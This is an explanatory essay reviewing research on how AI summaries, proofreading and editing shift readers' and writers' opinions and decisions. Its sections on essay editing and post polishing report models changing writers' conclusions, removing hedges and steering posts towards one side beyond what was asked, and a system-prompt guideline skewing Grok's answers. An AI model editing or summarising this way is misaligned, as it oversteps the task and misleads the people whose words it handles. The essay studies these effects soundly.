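People who generally trusted AI were also easier to persuade, although this varied with the type of summary and the outcome measured. Trust strengthened the effect of summaries of benefits on attitudes, the effect of summaries of harms on support for policies, and the effect of both on what people intended to do.

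These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because people rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page. Someone who found the summary convincing might then have reported more trust in AI.

People in the experiment also had little chance to resist the summaries' influence. They couldn't click on the results, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. A researcher who opened the papers would learn much more about the other side. AI assistants aren't usually told to leave out half the evidence, so ordinary summaries should normally have less effect than these did.

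### From opinions to decisions

Changing a rating has no consequences for participants, so Xu and colleagues also asked how likely they were to do things such as drink raw milk, and whether they supported policies such as restricting its sale. Summaries of harms changed both answers slightly less than they had changed attitudes (d = 0.21 and 0.23). Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either (d = 0.09 and 0.04).

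The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that warnings change behaviour but praise doesn't.

Alessa and colleagues found a much larger effect on shopping decisions. According to UC San Diego, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of such reviews, and said whether they would buy each product. The researchers added this experiment after a peer reviewer objected that their paper compared only texts and had not tested whether changes in tone affect what people do.

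Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after reading an AI summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review. The published abstract by Alessa and colleagues describes this as being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes summary readers about 60% more likely to say they would buy. The price they were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%.

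The researchers chose these summaries because they were badly wrong, each making a negative or neutral review sound positive. People who read that a headset is good, when the reviewer thought it was poor, will naturally be keener to buy it. The result shows that readers act on these mistakes when they can't see the original review, but most summaries don't contain such errors.

We can make a rough estimate for ordinary summaries. The models changed the tone of about 26% of the texts they summarised. If the other summaries had no effect on buying, the average effect across all summaries would be about

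0.26 × 31 ≈ 8 percentage points

The true average is probably lower, because some summaries make a review sound worse instead of better, and the experiment used extreme examples. But a summary can also mislead a buyer without changing the review's overall tone, for instance by leaving out that the battery fails after a month.

Participants in the experiment spent no money, but *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* provides evidence from real sales on Amazon. It found that sellers who probably manipulated their reviews received more positive AI summaries than other sellers, after allowing for average ratings. Once Amazon introduced the summaries, these sellers rose further in the sales rankings than their competitors. The researchers had to infer who was manipulating reviews, and the sellers may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that slanted summaries can affect what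 people buy.

However, early interest may not reliably predict the final decision. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Lee reports a field experiment with car buyers who saw summaries of reviews. When a summary included both good and bad points, labelling it as AI-written led to more appointments with dealers but fewer purchases. When it included only good points, the label led to fewer appointments but more purchases.

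### Two evidence reviews, one with AI

Writing a research report requires combining many sources, unlike rating raw milk or choosing a headset. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, carried out with two UK government departments.

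In early 2024, two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had similar experience and received the same briefing and rules about which studies to include. One worked without AI. The other found papers with the AI search tools Elicit and Consensus, then used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to screen papers, summarise them and draft parts of the report.

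The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, compared with 117.75 for the other. Most of the saving came from analysing the papers, which took 15 hours instead of 34. But revisions took 27 hours instead of 18.25, because the first draft was weaker.

The two reviews cited 20 and 22 studies, but had only four in common. Eight of the studies in the AI-assisted review dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one in the other. Half of the AI-assisted review's studies focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the other.

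Egan and colleagues judged that two of the three conclusions in each review were similar in theme, as were four of the six ways each review said technology affects growth or productivity. This is a generous standard, because findings can share a theme but have different implications. Under "cost barriers", for example, the human review said that larger firms can more easily absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs and make it easier to enter a market, particularly for smaller firms. Readers of the human review would therefore expect technology to favour large firms, which readers of the AI-assisted review might not, since it suggests that technology could help small firms catch up.

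The reviews differed even more in the conclusions that appeared in only one of them. The human review recommended making business-to-business markets more transparent so that firms could invest better in things such as training, while the AI-assisted review recommended that manufacturers embrace robotics.

With only one researcher per method, we can't tell whether AI caused these differences. Two people working without AI might have disagreed just as much, especially on such a broad topic with no agreed list of essential studies. AI also helped with the search and the drafting, so we can't attribute the differences to the summaries in particular.

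The comparison suggests that summaries could affect a conclusion by obscuring how studies relate to each other. Claude worked best on one paper at a time and made subtle errors when the researcher asked it to combine many summaries. The senior staff who checked both drafts thought the human review explained better how the studies related, while the AI-assisted review tended to present findings in isolation. They knew which draft was which, so their expectations may have influenced them. Still, the problem is plausible. Ten accurate summaries of phone-ban studies may not reveal that two disagree because one covered primary schools and the other secondary schools.

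A summary can also lead a researcher to discard a relevant paper. Claude once said that a study did not cover the UK, because the study mentioned it only in a footnote. The researcher checked the paper and caught the mistake.

All these tools are several generations old, so the time they saved and the errors they made are weak evidence about current ones. The results may not apply to other fields either. Avis and colleagues (2026), who studied AI tools for rapid evidence reviews in international development, argue that the norms and practices for reviewing evidence in that field differ significantly from those in areas such as health research.

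### What do readers gain?

Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summaries than from full texts, and were better at applying what they had learned to related subjects. Someone who has time to read two papers in full might therefore reach a better-informed conclusion by reading ten summaries instead, even if each is somewhat distorted.

Remembering more facts doesn't protect readers from framing, though. A person could read any of the AI accounts of the Seattle strike and correctly recall when it happened and how many workers took part. A quiz on those facts could show that people had learned a lot without showing that the account had also changed their opinions.

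AI tools can also help people understand papers that would otherwise be too difficult. The researcher on the AI-assisted evidence review had the chatbots explain unfamiliar statistical methods in simple steps, then asked follow-up questions. Without this help, the researcher might have relied on the abstract or misunderstood the study.

AI advice can sometimes reduce a person's biases. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and US faced four scenarios, each designed to trigger a well-known bias, such as anchoring or the sunk cost fallacy. Some people saw AI advice automatically, some had to click for it, some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some had no AI. Whether the advice reduced a bias depended on which bias it was and how the researchers presented the advice. People who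 use AI only for search, summaries and proofreading try to avoid this kind of advice about a decision, and a plain summary might not have the same benefit.

### How close are these studies to ordinary research?

The researcher in the earlier example has gathered ten papers on phone bans and asks an AI to summarise them. She chose the question and the papers, hasn't told the AI to favour a side, and can open any of the papers. Some studies resemble her situation more closely than others.

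| Study | Similar to her situation | Different from her situation | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | The AI summarised real texts without an instruction to slant them | The researchers picked badly distorted summaries, and people made imaginary purchases | Low |
| Xu and colleagues | People saw the summary next to its sources and gave their own opinions | The summaries were deliberately one-sided, and people could not open the sources | Low to moderate |
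| Shu and colleagues, default account | The account was accurate, and nobody had told the AI to take a side | People did not choose the topic and had no sources to check | Moderate |
| Egan and colleagues | A researcher selected papers, used AI summaries and drew conclusions | AI also helped with the search and drafting, and only one person used each method | High for the task, but very weak as evidence of cause |

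The best evidence that summaries change minds therefore comes from the experiments that least resemble her work. She would probably be harder to influence than their participants, because she knows more about her subject and can check the papers. But she would also read ten summaries instead of one or two, and if the assistant has a default bias, it could push all ten in the same direction.

Egan and colleagues suggest giving researchers with and without AI the same fixed set of papers, which would rule out differences caused by finding different papers. With enough researchers, and with AI used only to write summaries, this experiment could show whether the summaries change their conclusions.

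## Does AI proofreading change what a text says?

People who ask an AI to "proofread" a text may get back anything from a few corrected commas to a new text, and the risk to their argument depends on which. Suppose the phone-ban researcher's draft contains the sentence "The ban seem to have raised grades a bit, perhaps only among weaker pupils." These are invented examples of what an AI could return:

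| Task | What the AI changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Clear errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation | "The ban seems to have raised grades a bit, perhaps only among weaker pupils." |
| Polishing | Wording and flow as well, while trying to keep the meaning | "The ban appears to have modestly improved grades, perhaps mainly among weaker pupils." |
| Rewriting | Anything, including the structure and the choice of points | "The ban raised attainment, especially among weaker pupils." |

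The polished version replaces the researcher's "only" with "mainly", which suggests that stronger pupils benefited too. It also drops "seem" and "perhaps", so it sounds more certain than she was.

Researchers who develop grammar-correction software make a similar distinction between "minimal" and "fluency" editing. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines minimal editing as fixing only what is clearly wrong, without trying to make the text more fluent. The standard tests penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that LLMs do well at fluency editing but tend to change more than minimal editing allows, a problem known in the field as over-correction.

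### What AI editing did to 86 student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues had AI models revise essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each student's first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each AI revision with the student's own. Their instructions to the models ranged from revising the grammar to expanding on the essay's ideas.

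The researchers measured the changes partly with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. They treated each list as a point in space and plotted the points along the two directions in which they differed most. An arrow from a first draft to its revision shows how far the essay moved and which way. The arrows for the models' revisions were longer than those for the students' and mostly pointed the same way.

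They also compared how often each word appeared before and after editing, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as they share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

The models therefore replaced far more of the students' words than the students did themselves. But the divergence doesn't measure whether the argument changed. If an AI changes "phone bans help pupils" to "phone bans benefit pupils", one word in four is different and the divergence is 0.25 (using base-2 logarithms). Changing "help" to "harm" also gives 0.25. If the AI swaps two words, turning "the perks do not outweigh the cons" into "the cons do not outweigh the perks", the divergence is 0, although the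 meaning is reversed.

Claude Haiku made nearly that swap in the grammar edit described earlier. In the edited version, America is not ready for self-driving cars because their drawbacks do not outweigh their benefits, which hardly makes sense. A word count would barely reflect this error, even though it matters more than many changes of style.

Embeddings reflect word order and context, so they are better at this, but they still mix argument with style. The arrows suggest that style explains much of the common movement. The students had argued both for and against the cars, and the edited essays ended up in a part of the space that no human essay occupied. If the models had mainly turned opponents into supporters, the edited essays should have ended up among those of students who supported the cars.

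The models changed the style. In general revisions, they used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. They also used more positive words (up 37% to 54%) and more negative ones (up 24% to 38%). This makes a text more emotional but doesn't show which side it favours. In *CLEAR*, however, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked other models to improve arguments, including essays from the same collection, and the English texts became more negative in tone. Those models mostly shortened the longer texts and merged sentences.

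Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed the writers' conclusions and moved essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They give examples, but they did not count how many of the 86 essays changed sides, and that number can't be inferred from the common direction of the arrows.

### How much of this was proofreading?

The researchers describe one of their prompts as asking for minimal edits, but its wording was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." It included no request for restraint, so the large changes the models made are less alarming than they may seem. Claude Haiku changed the students' vocabulary even more with this prompt (an average divergence of 0.570) than when asked for a general revision.

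The grammar instruction is a fairer test of proofreading, and its effects were much smaller. With one embedding model and no expert comments in the prompt, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" edits. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. The units have no everyday meaning, but the grammar edits moved the essays about a fifth as far as the "minimal" edits for GPT-5 mini and about a ninth as far for Gemini.

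Removing the expert comments from the prompt also reduced how far the grammar edits moved the essays, by about two-thirds. Measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini's edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them, and Gemini's moved them by 0.033 and 0.012. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to revise the grammar.

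In one complete example, a "grammar" edit by GPT-5 mini changed both a student's conclusion and the student's recommendations. The student had concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance to society than a help, and had recommended improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. The edited version called self-driving cars "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" and recommended continuing to test them under careful regulation. The student had not recommended more testing or waiting for better technology.

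The same edit made the essay harsher elsewhere. It added an opening statement that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits, and a warning that hackers could do more damage than typical human mistakes. The student also wrote more about hackers in their own second draft, so the expert may have asked for this. That would explain some of the additions, but not why the model softened the conclusion.

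In another essay, both GPT-5 mini's revision and the student's own changed the conclusion. The student's first draft weighed up both sides and concluded that the writer was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. After a general revision by GPT-5 mini, the essay supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology, though its writer still wouldn't buy one. The student's own revision was more opposed to the cars than the first draft. It argued that society should not popularise them at all, and added arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers.

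The student may therefore have changed the argument at least as much as the model did. But a student who changes her own argument does so deliberately, while one who accepts an edit may not know that it changed her argument. A revision with a short arrow may still have altered the original meaning, and the writer might not object to one with a long arrow. In this essay, the grammar edit kept the writer's wariness and her decision not to buy a car.

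### When people choose how much help to use

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a 100-person experiment on money and happiness. The share of essays that were neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than in the control group, in relative terms. If 40% of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Heavy users asked the chatbot (GPT-4o mini) for much more than proofreading. One participant had it write a conclusion and a one-line ending, then asked it to condense the whole essay. The neutral essays may therefore reflect how the chatbot writes about money and happiness when someone leaves the writing to it.

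Light users' essays resembled the control group's. The researchers counted people as light users if they said that the AI had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat logs were consistent with that. But a light user could still have had the AI generate more than a third of an essay, and light use sometimes changed the writer's own wording.

One light user asked a chatbot how to make a draft clearer and used its suggested opening word for word. The draft also said "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness", while the final essay said only that money "is not strictly necessary". It isn't clear whether the writer or the chatbot softened this claim, and the writer may well have preferred the new version.

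Some people may have used the AI heavily because they had no firm opinion to begin with. The researchers could have checked this by asking for people's opinions beforehand, but their first questionnaire covered AI and writing habits instead. Afterwards, they asked people how well the essay reflected their views, but did not compare their beliefs about money before and after.

The same paper compares AI-written and human peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. For papers that had both kinds of review, the average score was 4.43 in reviews that a detector classified as AI-written and 4.13 in human reviews. The gap is 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The people who submitted the AI-written reviews had apparently left the whole review to an AI, against the conference's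 rules. At the other conference, Kim and colleagues compared a ban on LLMs with a policy that allowed polishing, and scores hardly differed.

### What happens under strict instructions

*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that an AI can proofread a text without changing what it says, although the study was designed to test whether software can distinguish human posts about disasters from AI-written ones. For part of the test material, Zhou and Zhan had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proofread 3,000 human posts.

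Their prompt was much stricter than a request to revise an essay for grammar. They told the model to correct only spelling, grammar, punctuation and obvious typing mistakes, and to return an acceptable post unchanged. They also prohibited changes such as paraphrasing, improving the style, or altering the tone, numbers or place names.

After the researchers cleaned the data, 51.67% of the proofread posts were identical to the originals. In a second set of 1,500 posts, 59.9% were identical. One edit changed the wording about the number of earthquake victims from "has grown up to 319" to "has grown to 319".

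The posts that came back unchanged kept their meaning, but Zhou and Zhan did not measure whether the other posts did. The posts were also short. If an essay consisted of ten passages, each with the same 52% chance of coming back unchanged, the whole essay would come back unchanged only about once in 700 times, so its writer would usually have some edits to check.

Older evidence is consistent with this. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) estimated how much of the text in conference peer reviews AI had substantially modified, based on words that AI models tend to use. Having ChatGPT correct typing and grammar mistakes raised the estimate only slightly, so proofreading alone could not explain the rise in AI wording after ChatGPT appeared. But because this method looks at vocabulary, it could miss small changes that affect meaning,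 such as the deletion of "perhaps".

Over-correction seems to be worst when a text needs no correction. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of professional writing in Chinese, found that models made the most unnecessary changes per text in passages without errors. It attributes this to the request to correct errors, which leads models to find something to change. Models also over-corrected more when they corrected a text twice. A final AI proofread of a careful writer's finished draft may therefore carry a greater risk of unnecessary changes than proofreading a draft full of mistakes.

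The prompt in *CrisisFake* explicitly allowed the model to change nothing, which may have helped, but nobody compared the same prompt with and without that permission. Wording does affect how a model edits. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the prompt could switch a GPT model between minimal and fluency editing.

Another method is to have the model correct the same text several times and keep only the edits that recur, as *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* proposes. Suppose the model corrects the researcher's sentence five times. All five versions change "seem" to "seems", but only one removes "perhaps". If the software keeps edits that appear in at least four versions, it corrects the verb and leaves "perhaps" alone. This filters out occasional changes, but if a model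 consistently makes sentences more confident, all five versions may lose the "perhaps", and the software will then remove it.

### When polishing favours one side

Unlike the essay study, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) scored the stance of each text before and after editing. The researchers gave old Twitter posts, each for or against something such as feminism or atheism, to nine LLMs from five families. They asked the models to make each post better, more engaging or more polished while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Results were similar in a second task, in which the models turned one-sentence arguments on subjects such as gun control into posts.

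To score the posts, the researchers trained five classifiers for each topic. Each compares a post's embedding with the average embedding of posts for and against, and the combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The shift is the edited post's score minus the original's. One writer had posted, with some irony, that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". After Llama 3.1 8B improved the post, being an advocate for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965:

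shift = 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261

On average, edits by Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of feminism, abortion rights, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, though for some models and topics the shift was not statistically significant. If the models had only made each opinion clearer, supporters' posts would have become more favourable and opponents' posts less favourable, and in a balanced set of posts these shifts would largely have cancelled out.

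The main analysis left out posts that changed sides altogether, because few people would publish a post that contradicts them. But these cases also show which way the models leaned. The table gives the percentage of edited posts that changed sides, for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model in the study:

| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | Luna: against → for | Luna: for → against |
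|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | Under 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 1% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 12% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some of the reversals look like misunderstood sarcasm. One person mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B turned this into a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Luna reversed a text's position much less often than Gemma did, which suggests that better models make fewer such mistakes. But Luna's reversals on feminism and climate change were still heavily one-sided.

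The classifiers made mistakes too. They matched the human labels on about 87% of the original posts, and people never judged the edited ones. The score also measures confidence, so a rise from 0.7 to 0.97 may mean that a post became easier to classify, not that its opinion became more extreme. If the classifiers associate cheerful, polished language with supporting feminism, they would exaggerate the shift. But random errors alone would not produce 61% in one direction and under 1% in the other.

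The researchers also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements. Models that expressed more favourable opinions tended to shift posts further in favour (correlation 0.41). This accounts for only about 17% of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17), so a user can't reliably predict how a chatbot will edit a text by asking for its opinion.

Atheism is the clearest exception. The models wrote favourably about it but tended to shift posts against it. Many of the posts labelled as opposing atheism were simply religious, and when a model polished them, it added phrases such as "Send prayers", which the classifiers scored as stronger opposition to atheism. These examples suggest that the models may have exaggerated whatever a post was about, without favouring religion.

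Hidden instructions can also change the direction of the shift. When the researchers told Gemma that it supported conservative views, its shift in favour of abortion rights weakened and, with stronger wording, reversed. They found a real case on X, where users can press a button to have the chatbot Grok explain a post. When they used X's published prompt on 78 posts about abortion, Grok backed up pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the gap came from one guideline telling Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

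None of these prompts asked only for corrections. The results apply to someone who tells an AI to "make this read better", and probably much less to someone who asks it to correct spelling mistakes. Software can make it hard for users to tell these requests apart. LinkedIn offered a button to improve posts for more than two years. It withdrew the button in 2026 and, according to a headline that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, launched a proofreader.

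### How small edits could add up

A shift of a few hundredths in one post would hardly matter. Tsirtsis and colleagues mathematically modeled what could happen if many people kept reading each other's AI-edited posts. Their model extends Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model of social influence.

The simplest case is a group of identical people. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by combining their starting opinion with what they read in other people's edited posts:

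new opinion = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν]

The symbols mean the following:

- x₀ is the starting opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (for).
- x is the current opinion, before the AI edits the post.
- λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to what they read.
- m is the weight of the writer's own opinion in the edited post. If m is 1, the AI changes nothing.
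- ν (nu) is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post. A post that already expresses ν keeps its stance.

Opinions stop changing when the new opinion equals the old one. If we call that final opinion x* and solve for it, we get:

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

(The paper writes this as x̃ and uses x* for the outcome without AI.)

Suppose that everyone starts out neutral, at x₀ = 0.5, and the AI pulls posts weakly (m = 0.9) towards a favourable opinion of ν = 0.8. A single edit changes the stance of a post from 0.50 to

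0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

If people are not very stubborn, with λ = 0.2, their opinions eventually settle at

x* = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.164 / 0.28 ≈ 0.59

By then, opinions have moved by nearly 0.09, almost three times as far as one edit moved a post. The shift grows because people who read the edited posts change their minds slightly and write their next posts from the new position, and the AI edits those posts too. The average opinion is 0.524 after one round and 0.569 after five. The changes get smaller because everyone's starting opinion keeps pulling them back.

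The result depends heavily on stubbornness (λ). Opinions would settle at about 0.70 if λ were 0.05, and at about 0.53 if it were 0.5, which is slightly less than the shift from a single edit. With this AI, the group amplifies the shift only if λ is below about 0.47. If λ were 0, everyone would end up at the AI's preferred opinion, however weak each edit was.

The example also assumes that everyone uses the same AI for every post. If only one post in ten went through the AI and everyone read a representative mixture, opinions would settle at about 0.51. If half the posts went through an AI that pulled towards 0.8 and half through one that pulled equally hard towards 0.2, the average opinion wouldn't move. The argument therefore depends as much on the shared direction of the shifts across companies' models as on their size.

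Another assumption in the example is that readers take an edited post as the writer's real opinion, even if it sounds like AI. The writers also never reject an edit, although real writers sometimes would, if perhaps not always noticing one that changes their meaning. The writers in the example change their minds by reading other people's posts, not by rereading their own. AI editing could therefore influence readers even if the edits to a writer's post had no effect on that writer's own beliefs.

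The researchers also simulated less uniform groups, using real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users and edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of the users edited their posts with AI, the long-run shift in opinions on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit, depending on how stubborn the users were and what opinions they started with. The opinions and the way people influenced each other were simulated, and the researchers say that measuring the effect would take a large study on an actual platform.

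Researchers who read and cite each other's AI-edited papers might form a similar network. If an AI edit removes "perhaps" from a paper on phone bans, the next author who reads it could become a little more confident, and that author's paper could then lose another qualification. But researchers can also return to the original data, which AI edits to the prose don't change. Those who do should stay closer to their starting point than a stubbornness of 0.2 implies.

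## Do people notice the influence, and does a warning help?

Writers can reject an AI edit that changes their meaning, and readers can discount a slanted summary, but only if they notice the problem. People who use an AI only for search, summaries and proofreading tend to assume they would notice. If asked whether the AI had affected their conclusions, many would say it didn't feel that way.

### What people can report about their own thinking

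In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier psychology experiments and argued that people know what they think but can't observe the process that led them to think it. On this view, when asked why they hold an opinion, people name whatever cause seems plausible. They will be right if the real cause was easy to notice and is the kind of thing they expect to change minds, but will probably be wrong otherwise.

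In one of the experiments, in 1931, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of this until Maier, wandering around the room, casually set a cord in motion. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had also given some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not.

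People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe how Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who agreed with one another. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the answers could be checked. On average, these students remembered opposing busing all along. None of the participants said the discussion had changed their position.

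This research matters especially for people who use AI only for mechanical tasks, because hardly anyone expects a reading list or a grammar check to change their mind. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people won't mention these tools when they explain their opinions, whether or not the tools influenced them.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's experiments also found clear evidence that people could report on them. The critics recommended studying when people can do this instead of arguing about whether they can.

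A denial can therefore be some evidence, but it may be very weak. Suppose that an AI summary influences 30% of its readers, and that 80% of those readers and 90% of the others say it had no effect on them. (These numbers are invented.) Among all the people who deny any influence, the share whom the summary did influence is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%

Hearing someone's denial would lower our estimate only from 30% to 28%.

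### Estate agents and the list price

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except for the list price, which the researchers varied. According to EdgeProp, agents who saw a list price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in list price therefore raised the agents' average valuation by $14,550, or 48.5% of that difference.

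Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. It would be 0% for agents who ignored the list price and 100% for agents whose valuations rose dollar for dollar with it. Daniel Kahneman's account of the experiment, quoted in *yet more kahneman*, gives an index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The figures for agents probably differ because the agents made more than one estimate.

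A column on interest.co.nz reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the students said the list price had no influence on them. The two groups may therefore have differed less than Kahneman's account suggests. He writes that the students conceded that the list price had influenced them, while the agents took pride in having ignored it.

Outside an experiment, the list price is usually some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents were not necessarily mistaken to use it. But they were wrong about how they had reached their valuations. A researcher who says she ignored an AI's summary and relied on the papers could be wrong in the same way, even if the summary was good.

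### Accepting altered answers

Researchers can also test awareness by secretly changing a person's answer and checking whether the person notices. In the first of these "choice blindness" experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they preferred. They then sometimes handed over the photograph the person had not chosen and asked for an explanation of the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

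Hall and colleagues (2012) extended the method to moral opinions. People rated statements on a paper questionnaire, and a hidden trick then reversed the meaning of some of those statements. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers. Wu reports that in experiments of this kind, people notice between a third and a half of the changes at the time. Many of those who miss a change then defend the opposite of their original position.

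Strandberg and colleagues (2018) changed people's answers to political questions to the opposite position, and people corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked to argue for those answers. This fits the finding from the essay experiments that people move towards positions they have argued for.

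In Wu's own experiment, fifty people read pairs of answers written by AI chatbots and picked the better one in each pair. Four times, each person was then shown the answer they had rejected as if it were their choice, and asked why they had picked it. People reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. When the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant praised the answer they had rejected as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

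People noticed some of the other 91% of swaps without reporting them at the time. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick when the researcher questioned them afterwards, and some of the reasons people gave fitted their original choice. Participants were also judging text that someone else had written, on questions they may not have cared about.

### Approving an edited draft

Approving an edited draft is more like these experiments than like anchoring or reading one-sided arguments, because the writer expresses a view, receives a slightly different version and accepts it as her own. If an AI deletes "perhaps" from the phone-ban researcher's main finding and she then defends the stronger claim at a conference, she is in much the same position as the people who argued for their altered answers.

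However, the experimenters hid their changes, whereas a writer knows that the AI has edited her text and can usually compare the two versions. She also knows her argument better than most people know their survey answers. But a missing "perhaps" is harder to spot than a reversed opinion, although it would probably change her beliefs less.

No study appears to have tested this directly by having an AI alter the stance of people's own drafts and later asking for their opinions. The closest is probably *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, in which British adults wrote their own paragraphs and also had an AI write paragraphs for them. They rarely edited the AI's paragraphs, and they preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

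On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers themselves 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the other version. Most of the writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

The effect was weaker, but still clear, when the AI worked from a writer's full paragraph. Across 20 scales, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 6.0 points when the researchers told the AI to "improve" the paragraph, and by 10.5 points when it had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion.

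The writers may not have overlooked anything, since a person with firm opinions who writes hesitantly could reasonably feel that a more confident paragraph is closer to what she thinks. The comparison also shows how the writers appeared to other people, not whether their own opinions changed.

### Can a warning help?

Warnings did not remove the shift in the 2026 co-writing experiments. A follow-up to the study of British writers, with 669 new participants, also tested warnings. Some participants had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme, before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. The notices had no reliable effect on how often participants edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

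Requarth describes a 1997 study in which a warning failed. Fogg and Nass told some players of a guessing game that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing, but these players still felt better and rated their own performance higher than players who received generic feedback.

Two studies published in 2026 had more success. In the first, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, which all had the same 60:40 mixture of colours. The researchers then had participants diagnose 25 more pictures without the AI to see whether they had learned its mistake.

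In the first experiment, the warning gave the AI's error rate. In the other two, it said only that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased or wrong. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
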